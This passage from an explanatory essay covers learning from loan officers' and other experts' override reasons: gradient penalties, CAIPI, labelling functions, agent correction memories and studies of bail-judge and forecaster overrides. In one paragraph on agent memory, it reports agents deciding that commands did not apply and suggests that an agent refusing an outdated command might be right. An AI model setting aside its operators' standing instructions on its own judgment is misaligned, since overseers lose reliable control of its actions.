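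- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two penalties count.

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, and the second is new. If nobody marks anything, the second term is zero and training proceeds as usual.

Suppose the loan office's model has two inputs, the length of an employment gap in years (x₁) and the number of missed payments (x₂), and estimates the probability of default as

p = σ(−3 + w₁x₁ + 0.8x₂).

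The weight w₁ starts at 1. The carer has a two-year gap and no missed payments, so p = σ(−1), or 27%, and the software recommends declining her. The officer lends anyway and marks the gap as irrelevant, and the carer repays. With two outcomes, the inner sum is log p + log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to the gap is (1 − 2p)w₁ = 0.46. Squaring the gradient and multiplying by λ₁ gives a penalty of 0.21λ₁, to which missed payments add nothing because the officer didn't mark them as irrelevant.

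| Weight on the gap (w₁) | Carer's estimated risk | Prediction loss | Penalty before multiplying by λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 6.9% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 4.7% | 0.05 | 0 |

Both terms favour a lower weight in this case, and at 0.2 the software would recommend the loan. But the model has only one weight for gaps, so marking the carer's gap lowers the estimated risk for the warehouse worker too. A more flexible model could treat the two applicants differently if it also had an input for why each stopped working.

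Engineers normally choose a number like λ₁ by testing which value predicts best on cases held back from training. Ross and colleagues advise against this because the held-back cases may contain the same misleading pattern, in which case a model that uses the pattern would score well. They suggest raising λ₁ until the two terms are about the same size, which in the first row of the table means a λ₁ of about 1.5. This advice suits an office that doubts the practices it inherited, since all its test cases come from the same old files.

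Their main test used pictures of handwritten digits with a grey square added to a corner of each. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly but only 55% of the test pictures. Adding a penalty to the loss for using the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on pictures without squares. On simpler coloured images, changing the rule that the network learned required annotations on roughly 1,000 examples, or 50 if every small training batch included some of them. An office with only a few overrides a week would need to include annotated examples in every batch.

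The penalty can't make up for wrong labels. The office's old file held 100 applicants with long gaps, of whom 90 counted as bad loans only because officers had refused them. Suppose all 100 had two-year gaps and no missed payments, and the rest of the model stays fixed. Without a penalty, training would give the gap a weight of about 2.6, and the model would estimate the risk at 90%. If officers then mark the gap as irrelevant in every case, the estimate falls, but never below 50%. At exactly 50% the factor (1 − 2p) is zero, so the penalty disappears even though the model still relies heavily on the gap, and any lower estimate fits the 90 false labels less well. The software would go on declining carers whatever the value of λ₁. Another form of penalty could avoid this problem, but the false labels would still push the estimate up, so the office should correct them first.

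Ross and colleagues also offer a method for cases where nobody knows which inputs to mark. It trains one model, then a second that is penalized for relying on the inputs the first used most, and so on. Experts then choose among models that are about equally accurate for different reasons. On the digits, the second model had already stopped depending on the squares. Loan officers could choose in an afternoon between, for example, a model that relies on employment gaps and one that relies on existing debts.

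### Correcting the model's own explanation

An officer can mark an input as irrelevant only if she knows that the model used it. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed *explanatory interactive learning*, in which the model shows its grounds and a person corrects them. Their method, CAIPI, repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a case that it would learn a lot from, and predicts the answer.
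2. It shows the person the prediction and the parts of the case that influenced it most.
3. The person corrects the prediction if it is wrong. If the prediction is right but the explanation isn't, the person marks the parts that shouldn't have mattered.
4. The program makes copies of the case in which the marked parts have random or altered values, gives the copies the same label, and retrains on everything.

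The copies teach the model that the answer stays the same when the marked part changes. Unlike the gradient penalty, this method can be used with almost any kind of model. In a test on pictures of clothing with misleading patches in the corners, accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one altered copy per picture. With more copies, it passed the 85% that the gradient penalty achieved. A program simulated the person and always gave complete and correct corrections. The copies had little effect on one type of model that tends to spread its weight over many inputs, so the results depend on the model as well as the quality of the corrections.

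In CAIPI, users correct the model's explanation only when its prediction was right. After a wrong prediction they give only the right answer, since the explanation must have been wrong too, so their reasons for rejecting the prediction aren't recorded. Override forms do the reverse. Officers give reasons only when they disagree with a recommendation, so the forms miss cases where the model was right for the wrong reason. Suppose the software recommends approving a former plant worker because of his years of steady wages there, and the officer approves him because he has started a new job. Since the officer doesn't override the recommendation, the office never finds out that the model was right by luck. The random sample of acceptances suggested earlier would catch some of these cases, provided the software also shows officers why it recommended approval.

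The loan office could still apply the fourth step to overrides. After the carer repays, it could add copies of her file with gaps of six months, one year and four years, all labelled as repaid. But those three loans were never made. If a four-year gap does make default more likely, the office will have trained its model on invented evidence to the contrary. With a dozen copies per override, the invented loans could also soon outnumber its real loans to people with gaps.

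### Turning sentences into labels

Highlights and marks can refer only to things that are present in the case. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) let people write a sentence instead, which can also say that something is absent or that two things are close together. One task was to decide whether a news sentence implied that two people were married. An annotator might label an example "true" because the words "her husband" came within three words of the second name.

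Their system turned each explanation into a *labelling function*, a small program that labels a case or abstains:

1. A parser with about 200 hand-written grammar templates produced several possible readings of the explanation.
2. Filters removed readings that gave the wrong label to the example the person was explaining, gave every example the same label, or duplicated another reading.
3. The remaining functions labelled thousands of new examples.
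4. A statistical model estimated how reliable each function was from how often it agreed with the others, and combined their votes into one probable label per example.
5. An ordinary classifier learned from these labels, and could pick up patterns that nobody had mentioned.

The first filter does the same job as the cornerstone check in ripple-down rules, and it mattered more than the quality of the parser. Without any filters, the average F1 score fell from 46.6 to 31.2, whereas replacing the parser's readings with perfect ones raised it only to 46.8. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are right.

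| Task | F1 with 30 explanations | F1 with 60 plain labels, which took as long to collect | Plain labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in news articles | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Proteins and the enzymes that act on them | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

Explanations save the most work when labels are scarce, but training on plain labels works better once there are enough of them. People's explanations were also often not the best possible. In 57% of the cases that Hancock and colleagues examined, changing one element of the function that a perfect parser would have produced from the explanation made the function more accurate. This supports treating an officer's reason as a starting point that data can refine.

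In the loan office, "decline, because he worked at the plant and hasn't found a job" could become a function that labels such applicants as bad risks and gives no label to anyone else. The office could run it on old applications, including refused ones whose outcomes it will never see. This would fill the gaps left by selective labels with officers' opinions rather than repayment records, so the office should keep the two kinds of label separate. Fashions in reasons could also cause errors in the fourth step, because the statistical model may count agreement between officers' functions as evidence of accuracy even if the officers are all repeating one manager.

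### What language models do with comments

Hand-written grammars fail on phrasing that their designers didn't expect. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) replaced the grammar with a language model that translated explanations into labelling functions. Current language models can parse almost any comment, so choosing which training signal to turn it into is now harder than parsing it.

One possibility is to turn a reason into a new variable for the model. *Talking Back* (2025), which surveys ways for people to answer AI systems, points out that experts often reason with concepts that the system doesn't have but could derive from its inputs. A loan officer might write that an applicant is "overstretched", meaning that debt payments take up more than half of his income. A language model could propose that definition, and engineers could calculate the variable for every past applicant.

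A comment can also add information to preference data, the pairs of preferred and rejected answers that developers use to train language models. In an example from *Talking Back*, a teacher chooses between two explanations of a scientific idea and adds that the vocabulary of one suits her pupils better. An override produces a similar pair, which the capability-weighted preference model described earlier can learn from. The comment could show which feature of the case led to the choice, so that training doesn't attribute it to another feature. *Talking Back* treats incorporating free-text reasons into a system's memory and training as the main unsolved difficulty.

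Other systems turn comments into rules and leave the model unchanged. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Google Cloud that corrects the output of an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks in several steps. An expert comments on a case in ordinary language, and a language model drafts a rule with explicit conditions. Ordinary code then checks that the rule applies to that case and searches a sample for other cases the rule would change. If the rule would change cases it shouldn't, the language model adds conditions to exclude them, such as a supplier's name or a range of amounts. After at most three rounds, the expert approves or rejects the rule.

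This procedure protects against careless rules, but it tends to produce rules that are too narrow. After the plant closes, a rule drafted from one officer's comment should affect every applicant who worked there. If the software treats the other 19 as unintended matches, it will add conditions until the rule applies to only one man. The expert would have to notice this and ask for a broader version. Omran and colleagues built a working version for processing invoices but report no figures on whether it made the agent more accurate.

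The fourth option is a memory that the agent consults during later tasks, and it has the most detailed recent results. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) built 71 test scenarios for agents doing financial analysis or customer support. In a typical scenario, an agent worked on one company, received corrections, and later had to apply them to a different company. The agents' actions were real, but their tools returned prepared results, and the researchers wrote the corrections themselves. A language model graded how far the agent complied, over five runs per scenario.

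| What the agent had from earlier sessions | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Passages from old sessions that resembled the new task | 55% |
| Corrections rewritten as short commands and shown when they applied | 95% |

The differences were largest when agents had to learn from their own failed actions or find a correction among many others. For corrections that applied only under certain conditions, compliance rose from 53% with retrieved passages to 95% with commands. The full system scored between 93% and 97% on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. However, the same team built the system, the tests and the grading criteria. The stages also differed in several ways at once, so the results don't show how much the wording of the commands contributed.

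Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tried adding a one-sentence justification to each command. Compliance stayed the same or fell slightly on every model they tested, because the agent sometimes considered the justification and decided that the command didn't apply. They conclude that designers shouldn't try to persuade the model. But compliance is the right measure only while the command is right. An agent told to approve plant workers despite missed payments would keep approving them after the plant closed. If the agent also knew that the command was given because the plant deducted repayments from wages, it might refuse, and the test would count that as a failure. An office could leave the reason out of the command but still store it for reviewers, as it would with an exception in a tree.

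The system's way of resolving conflicts suits personal assistants better than lending. When two people's corrections disagree, it provides the current user's correction if there is one, otherwise the one with more support, and neither if they are still tied. That is sensible for the layout of a report, but in the loan office an applicant's recommendation would depend on which officer opened the file.

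Other recent work disagrees about how much a memory should keep. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), on agents deployed at IBM, found that compressing lessons into a checklist lost most of their value, and that the right amount of memory depended on the model. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) warns that stored lessons can reproduce earlier errors, and proposes keeping the original records and drawing fresh conclusions from them for each task. Both papers deal with lessons from an agent's own work rather than people's corrections. They still give an office reason to keep the officer's exact words after software has condensed them, because a bad summary is hard to replace without the original.

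### When the model has no variable for the fact

A model can't respond to information it doesn't receive, whatever its weights. Suppose a loan office's form asks for the employer's name, but the model uses only wages and credit history. One month, 100 applicants have steady wages and clean credit files. Twenty worked at a plant that has just closed, and each has a 40% chance of defaulting. The other 80 each have a 5% chance. The model recommends approving all 100, but officers refuse the 20 because the plant has closed.

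| What the office retrains on | Estimated risk, plant workers | Estimated risk, the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' refusals, counted as bad loans | 24% | 24% |
| Everyone's true outcomes, if the office could see them | 12% | 12% |
| True outcomes, with a field for "employer has closed" | 40% | 5% |

With either of the first two methods, the software would decline all 100 at the 8% cut-off. The officers were right about every plant worker, yet retraining on their decisions would harm 80 people they had no objection to. Even perfect outcome data wouldn't help, because the model has to produce the same estimate for two groups it can't distinguish. Officers would then have to override 80 recommendations a month to undo the effect of the first 20 overrides, and if the office retrained on those 80 too, the estimate would swing back.

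A reason can sound like a complaint about an existing input when the fault is a missing one. Ross and colleagues cite a model for patients with pneumonia that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals in the data had given patients with asthma better care from the start. A doctor might override the model and write "she has asthma". If engineers then marked asthma as irrelevant, the gradient penalty would push its effect towards zero, when asthma should raise the predicted risk. To correct this, the model needs an input for the care each patient received.

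An office can respond to a missing fact in three ways.

*Adding a field* is the most dependable option in the long run. A central list of closed employers, matched to the employer's name on the form, would cover all applicants without relying on officers to tick a box. But the model can't learn how to weigh a new field until outcomes arrive, which takes a year in this office. If officers refuse everyone the field applies to, there will never be any outcomes to learn from. Until there are, somebody has to set the field's effect by hand.

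*Extracting the fact from notes* lets the office look back at old cases. Suppose a language model reads the notes on 500 applications, of which 20 come from plant workers. The notes mention the closure for 10 of the 20. The model finds 9 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other applications, or about 5, so 9 of the 14 people it flags are affected. It misses the other 11 affected people, mostly because nobody wrote down the closure, so the office can't treat a blank as a "no".

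A worse problem is that officers write override comments after seeing the recommendation, so a variable taken from those comments is always empty when the model makes its recommendation. In the training data, the variable appears almost only where an officer refused the loan, so the model would learn that it predicts refusal and learn nothing about default. The variable has to come from notes that officers write for every applicant before the software makes its recommendation, such as a record of the first interview.

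*Sending such cases to a person* works from the first day. The software would make no recommendation for anyone who worked at the plant, and an officer would decide those cases, about 20 a month. This is also the best permanent answer for facts that are rare, change quickly or are hard to record. However, it requires some input that identifies the cases. The employer's name is enough for plant workers, but nothing on the form shows which applicants have parents who repaid three loans through a bad decade.

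For the plant closure, the office could use all three in turn. It could send the cases to officers this week, search the interview notes to learn how many earlier borrowers are affected, and add the field to the model once some of those loans have fallen due.

### When people disagree about the aim

An officer who expects a 12% chance of default and wants to lend anyway has no quarrel with the prediction. The office's 8% cut-off came from a cost of 8 for refusing a good borrower and 92 for lending to a bad one. If she also counts the harm to a good borrower who turns to a payday lender, and puts it at another 8, her cut-off is

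16 / (16 + 92) = 14.8%,

and lending at 12% is the right decision by her standard.

Suppose the office treats her approval as a correction to the model and retrains it until the estimate falls below 8%. The recommendation now matches her decision, but the prediction is false. If the bank uses the same estimates to decide how much to set aside for losses, it will expect fewer than 8 defaults in every 100 such loans and get 12. The next officer, who follows the 8% cut-off, will approve loans he would have refused had he known the risk.

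The two officers have the same file and accept the same estimate, but one lends and the other declines. A model returns one answer for each set of inputs, so retraining can't make it match both decisions. If engineers fit the model to all the officers' choices, the result depends on how many officers hold each view and how many cases they happen to handle. More data would make those numbers more precise but wouldn't show whose standard the office ought to use. The payment contracts in *Learning from Disagreement* create the same difficulty.

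To fix this, somebody with authority over lending policy has to decide whether harm to refused applicants counts, and how much. Engineers can then change the cut-off without changing the prediction. If refusal harms only people with no other source of credit, the policy also needs a variable for whether an applicant has one.

Some reasons belong to either group, depending on what the officer means. "Her gap shouldn't count against her" could mean that carers with gaps repay as often as anyone else, which repayment records could disprove. It could also mean that a lender shouldn't penalise people for looking after their parents even if they do default more often, which repayment records can't confirm or disprove. The gradient penalty can be used for either meaning, but in the second case the office should expect less accurate predictions and shouldn't treat the loss of accuracy as evidence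 that the officer was wrong.

### From reasons for labels to reasons for overrides

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from people explaining labels, or from researchers imitating people who correct a machine.

| Study | What the reasons were about | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|
| Zaidan and colleagues | Known labels of film reviews | One of the researchers |
| Ross and colleagues | Misleading features that the researchers had added | The researchers |
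| Teso and Kersting | Explanations of the model's correct predictions | A program |
| Hancock and colleagues | Labels for sentences | Graduate students, specialists, and someone who translated existing code into English |
| Vahdat and Vaezipoor | Agents' mistakes in staged tasks | The researchers |

None of the five studies used reasons people gave for overriding recommendations at work, which are harder to learn from in three ways. In the first three studies, the reasons supported answers the researchers already knew to be correct. An override may be a mistake, and training on a plausible reason for it would make the mistake more permanent. The annotators also had all the information the model had, whereas people often override because they have information the model lacks, so their reasons call for a new variable rather than different weights. Finally, the researchers could collect reasons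 for any example. An office gets them only when somebody disagrees with a recommendation, so its training data would include every complaint about employment gaps but none of the cases where a gap was a fair warning.

The methods for existing inputs should therefore transfer best to reasons that the office has already checked against outcomes, such as the carer's reason once enough people like her have repaid. For those reasons, marking one input can correct a model with far fewer cases than plain retraining needs. Labelling functions and language models carry over more easily as tools for sorting, since they can find every comment that mentions a closed employer whether or not the comments are right. The experiments offer little guidance on the plant closure, because the models tested with misleading squares and patches already had the information they needed but had learned to rely on the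 wrong features. The loan office's model won't have the information it needs until somebody adds the field.

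## Deciding which reasons to act on

Many overrides are mistakes, so an office could collect honest reasons, put each one into a form its software can use, and still make the software worse. Researchers have measured how often overrides are mistaken in courts, companies and hospitals.

### How good overrides are

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a risk score led to a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

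A strict judge releases few defendants, so few of them will miss court or be rearrested, even if she chooses badly whom to release. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 84.5% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 84.5% who had the lowest risk scores.

Selective labels make that comparison difficult, because judges had detained some of the low-scoring defendants. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so all the judges saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. For each judge, the researchers plotted the share of low-scoring defendants released against the share of those released who then missed court or were rearrested. They extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, which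 gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% for the whole low-scoring group. They then did the same for other score cut-offs.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. About 69% of all the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the standard error on that figure is 14 percentage points. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average.

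The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts behind the risk score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. The worse judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. After a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

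Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges which factors they considered when setting money bail, and 28 replied. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race. The survey was small and didn't ask about particular overrides, but it suggests that what people say they consider is related to how well they override. Years of experience made no significant difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

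These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so they had little private information, and loan officers could do better. The law also allowed the judges only one aim, to release most people while avoiding misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that their method is harder to apply to sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may legitimately have several aims.

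Overrides have a better record in demand forecasting. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies. Staff changed 75% of the statistical forecasts on average, and at three of the companies the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, such as raising a forecast from 600 to 650 when sales turn out to be 580. If staff had made only the downward changes, the error would have fallen by over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

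Large changes also helped more than small ones, which were often a waste of time. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that making a large change takes courage when senior managers may notice a failure, so people do it only with good reason. Participants in an online experiment don't have that worry, and in the experiments on naive advice weighting, the size of an adjustment was a poor guide to what people knew.

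In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reason for each change, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Those four companies therefore couldn't check which reasons led to changes that helped.

The share of overrides that reviewers judge appropriate varies too much across hospital studies to give a general rate. It ranged from 29.4% to 100% in the 23 studies that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed. For drug interaction alerts alone, it was 12% in one study and 84% in another. A hospital therefore has to review a sample of its own overrides to know how far to trust them.

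People may also fail to override the recommendations that most need correcting. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. An office that waited for overrides would then receive the fewest reasons about the algorithm's worst recommendations.

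### Testing for information that the inputs lack

The bail method needs dozens of decision-makers and thousands of cases. The test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, which swaps an expert's predictions between similar cases, is easier to run:

1. Find pairs of cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Compare the expert's predictions with the outcomes and add up the errors.
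3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two predictions. Then add up the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Work out how often the shuffled predictions did at least as well as the real ones.

The result of the last step is

τ = (1/K) Σₖ 1[ F(Dₖ) ≲ F(D₀) ],

where D₀ is the real data, D₁ to D_K are the shuffled versions, and F is the total error. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the shuffled version has the smaller error and 0 if it has the larger, with a coin toss to settle ties. A small τ means that an expert who used only the recorded inputs would have been unlikely to do so well by chance.

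Suppose two borrowers have identical forms. The officer puts the risk of default at 5% for one and 15% for the other, and the second borrower defaults. The squared errors add up to 0.05² + 0.85² = 0.725. Swapping the estimates raises the total to 0.15² + 0.95² = 0.925. The officer may have been lucky with one pair, but luck is a poor explanation if swapping makes the predictions worse in most of a hundred pairs.

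Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard score uses nine facts to estimate a patient's risk, and a doctor decides whether to admit the patient to hospital. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as incorrect if the patient died or had to come back within that time. They formed 500 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 23 of the pairs, doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 21 of those 23, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. If they had known nothing beyond the nine facts, they would have had an even chance of being right about each pair, and about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being right about at least 21.

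The doctors' decisions were nevertheless correct for 55% of patients, whereas admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60%. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might have stopped listening to the doctors, even though they may have known things the score leaves out, such as which patients were taking blood thinners.

The test can easily miss expertise when there are few cases. With 100 pairs instead of 500, τ for the same doctors was 0.061, too high to meet the usual cutoff of 0.05. The test also requires a known outcome for both cases in a pair, so the loan office could test only the risk estimates that officers gave for loans they made. Alur and colleagues add that the test doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, or for aims other than accuracy.

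The same procedure could test a reason. The office would record for every borrower whether the officer had cited family care, then swap those notes within pairs instead of the predictions. If borrowers with the note repaid more often than borrowers with otherwise identical forms, the reason contains information that the model lacks. Officers would have to make the note for all applicants, including those the software recommended approving.

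### Sixty loans and four defaults

Suppose the loan office's model gives a group of applicants with career gaps a 20% chance of default, so the software recommends declining them. Over a few years, officers approve 60 of them anyway and cite the gap as something the model treats too harshly. The model's estimate implies 12 defaults, but only 4 of the 60 default. If the true risk were 20% for each borrower, and one default didn't make another more likely, the chance of 4 or fewer would be

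P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(60, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁶⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4, ≈ 0.004.

The model was therefore almost certainly wrong about these 60 people, unless the office picked this reason out of many because its results looked good. If the office checked 20 reasons and none was informative, it would still have about an 8% chance of finding at least one result this striking.

It doesn't necessarily follow that the software should approve everyone with a career gap, because officers chose which 60 to approve. Suppose 300 such people applied and officers refused the other 240. At least two explanations fit the records equally well.

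| | Defaults among the 60 approved | Defaults among the 240 refused, if they had received loans | Risk for all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right about the group, and officers picked the safest applicants | 4 (7%) | 56 (23%) | 20% |
| The model is wrong about career gaps | 4 (7%) | 16 (7%) | 7% |

If the model is right about the group, approving everyone would be a costly mistake. The office should leave the software alone for now and find out how officers recognise the safe applicants, perhaps by asking them to compare someone they approved with someone they refused. If the model is wrong about gaps, the office should correct it and approve nearly all of them. More overrides of the same kind wouldn't help the office decide between these, because officers would still be choosing whom to approve.

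A small randomised trial would test whether the model is right about applicants with gaps. Officers first record which of these applicants they would approve and why, and lend to those people as usual. A lottery then picks 60 of the people they would have refused, and the office lends to them too. About 14 of the 60 should default if the model is right about the group, and about 4 if it is wrong about gaps. Suppose the office decides in advance to keep the model's estimate if 9 or more default. It would then reach the wrong conclusion about 4% of the time if the model is right and 2% of the time if it is wrong. The true default rate could also lie between these two predictions, in which case 60 loans would give only a rough estimate of it.

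At the office's usual costs (92 for a default, 8 for refusing a good borrower), 14 defaults among the 60 trial loans would cost it about as much as ten defaults, after counting the benefit of the 46 good loans. With only 4 defaults, it would come out slightly ahead. Making smaller loans would reduce the possible loss, but they are easier to repay, so the results might not apply to loans of the usual size. Default also hurts the borrower, so the office should probably leave out anyone whom officers have a specific reason to think can't afford the payments. The trial would then provide no evidence about such people.

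Instead of running a lottery, a large bank might be able to copy the bail study by assigning applicants to officers at random and comparing strict officers with lenient ones. This works only if some officers approve nearly everyone with a career gap, which is unlikely in an office of four.

### Whose reasons to weigh most

Most reasons will never be tested in a trial. If a reason states a fact, the office should check the fact first. A phone call to the plant is better evidence of a closure than any score for the officer who reported it. For reasons that are harder to check, an organisation needs a rule for how much weight to give them. The table shows how four rules would treat the plant closure if nobody made the phone call.

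| Weight reasons by | "The town's main employer has closed", in its first month | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Little weight, because the reason has no record | Favours familiar reasons |
| Agreement among experts | Full weight once several officers cite it | Experts may share a bias or a source |
| Outcome | No weight for a year, and none after that if officers refuse every plant worker | Outcomes arrive late and only for some decisions |
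| Review panel | Depends on whether the panel looks beyond the file | Expensive, and tied to existing standards |

Track records help predict performance. In the bail study, judges' performance in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with performance in the second half, after the researchers adjusted for statistical noise. But the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to rely on, even though the average judge had about 600 cases. A loan officer might have only 30 approvals against advice. If her true default rate on these approvals is 15%, she still has about a 15% chance of seeing two or fewer defaults, and a colleague with a true rate of 7% would average about two.

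Keeping a track record for each reason instead of each officer pools more cases, but it puts new reasons at a disadvantage. Three successes out of three don't make a reason certain to be right again, so a sensible office might start every reason off as if it had already been right in 5 of 10 earlier cases. "Local employer closed", right 3 times out of 3, would then score 8/13, or 62%. "Recently changed jobs", right 70 times out of 100, would score 75/110, or 68%. The familiar reason scores higher although the new one has never been wrong, and the office most needs new reasons after a distribution shift.

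Agreement among experts is quicker to measure. Suppose each officer's reason is right 70% of the time, and the office has no other evidence either way. If three officers reach the same view independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)³, or nearly 13 to 1. If all three learned it from the same handbook, their agreement adds no evidence beyond one officer's view, and the odds are still 7 to 3.

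People who agree on an override may also share a prejudice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a study of sentencing in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice. Black defendants tended to get longer sentences, which the review treats as a possible sign of bias. If most judges in a court depart in the same direction, a system that counts votes would learn their bias as if it were expertise, much as it learns a lack of skill in suppression bias. Agreement is therefore a good reason to investigate the overrides, but not enough to conclude that they are justified.

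Outcomes are the most direct evidence where they exist, and the 60 loans show their main limitation. Outcomes can also mislead when the person was aiming at something else. At the fourth company that Fildes and Goodwin studied, a retailer, the forecasters seemed terrible because their upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But instead of forecasting sales, they were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is deliberately more than the shops expect to sell.

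A panel can consider the whole case, as the reviewers in the medical studies did when they read patients' charts. Those reviewers' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when two people always agree, was between 0.79 and 0.97. But they had worked out shared criteria beforehand, mostly from guidelines and published research, so the high agreement shows that they applied those criteria consistently. If a doctor overrode an alert because the guideline behind it was out of date, the reviewers could still have unanimously judged the override "inappropriate". A panel can reduce this problem by phoning the doctor and by including someone who has no stake in the current guideline.

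Some organisations may be tempted to use working habits instead, since software records them automatically. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) scores people who check an AI system's output with the formula

score = 0.4 × time + 0.3 × (1 − self-correction) + 0.3 × consistency.

The score's time component is highest when reviews average 30 to 300 seconds. Self-correction is the share of their own decisions that reviewers later reverse, and consistency rises with the length of runs of confirming or correcting. A reviewer who spends a minute on each case, confirms everything and never reverses a decision gets the maximum score of 1. A reviewer who averages 400 seconds, reverses 10% of her decisions and switches between confirming and correcting after every two cases on average gets 0.67, though she may well be the better reviewer. The paper uses the score to illustrate this flaw, and argues that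 any weighting based purely on behaviour fails to separate expertise from overconfidence. Its alternative counts the score only for reviewers who concentrate on hard cases and whose corrections are not later overturned. That is an improvement, but a correction can also remain in place because nobody looked at it again.

No single rule suits every reason. For the loan office, I expect the reliable approach that takes the least work is to use agreement among officers to decide what to investigate, a small panel to decide what to change, and outcomes to decide whether to keep the change. Using officers' personal track records would require far more cases than the office has.

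### After the system changes

An update can make a model more accurate but its users' decisions worse. Suppose a model gives the right recommendation in 90 of every 100 cases, and the 10 errors are all carers whom it wrongly recommends declining. Officers have learned this, so they make no mistakes, overriding those 10 recommendations and accepting the rest. The office then retrains the model, and the new version gets 9 of the 10 carers right but makes 5 new errors about seasonal workers, whose cases the old version always got right. The model is now right in 94 cases, but officers still trust it on seasonal workers, so they correct the remaining error about carers and miss the 5 new ones.

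Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this conflict between a model's performance and its *compatibility* with what users have learned about it in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). In their user experiments, which Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* summarises, people worked with an AI system over many rounds and learned when to trust it. An update that broke the pattern they had learned made the team perform worse. The researchers found that developers could sometimes train a more compatible update without losing much accuracy. When a compatible update would lose too much accuracy, they recommend explaining to users how the model has changed.

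Before releasing an update, the loan office could list the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If most of them involve seasonal workers, the office can retrain the model to avoid those errors or warn officers about them. A notice that the model is "now more accurate" would probably do harm by encouraging officers to trust the software on cases it has started to get wrong.

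Once the software recommends approving carers, officers no longer override it in those cases, so they stop writing reasons about them. The same would happen if the change were wrong and officers went along with it, so a lack of overrides doesn't show that the change was right. The office can keep asking for reasons in a random sample of the affected cases, and should do so most often in the first few months.

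Some mistaken changes will get through anyway, so the office needs to be able to undo them. It should keep the old version running without showing officers its recommendations, so that it can easily find the cases where the two versions differ. It should write down in advance what result would make it return to the old version, such as 9 defaults in the first 60 loans to carers. It should also label each record with the version that officers saw, so that if it withdraws a mistaken version, it can keep decisions made under that version out of the training data.

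Changes that make the software stricter need stronger safeguards than changes that make it more lenient. If approving carers was a mistake, the office will find out when they default, but if it keeps declining plant workers after a new owner reopens the plant, it won't see whether they would have repaid. A stricter rule should therefore expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it with fresh evidence. Until then, the office could lend to a few of the affected applicants, chosen by lottery.

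### Reasons that are value judgements

None of these methods can settle whether the office should lend at a 12% risk to spare people from payday lenders. A trial could show how many refused applicants turn to such lenders and what happens to them, but the office would still have to decide how much it should be willing to lose to prevent this.

The decision belongs to whoever is accountable for the policy and has the power to change it. In a bank, that is the board or the managers it has put in charge of lending policy, within the limits of the law. For mandatory minimum crack sentences, it was Congress. Engineers shouldn't make the choice by default when they pick a cut-off or a training target.

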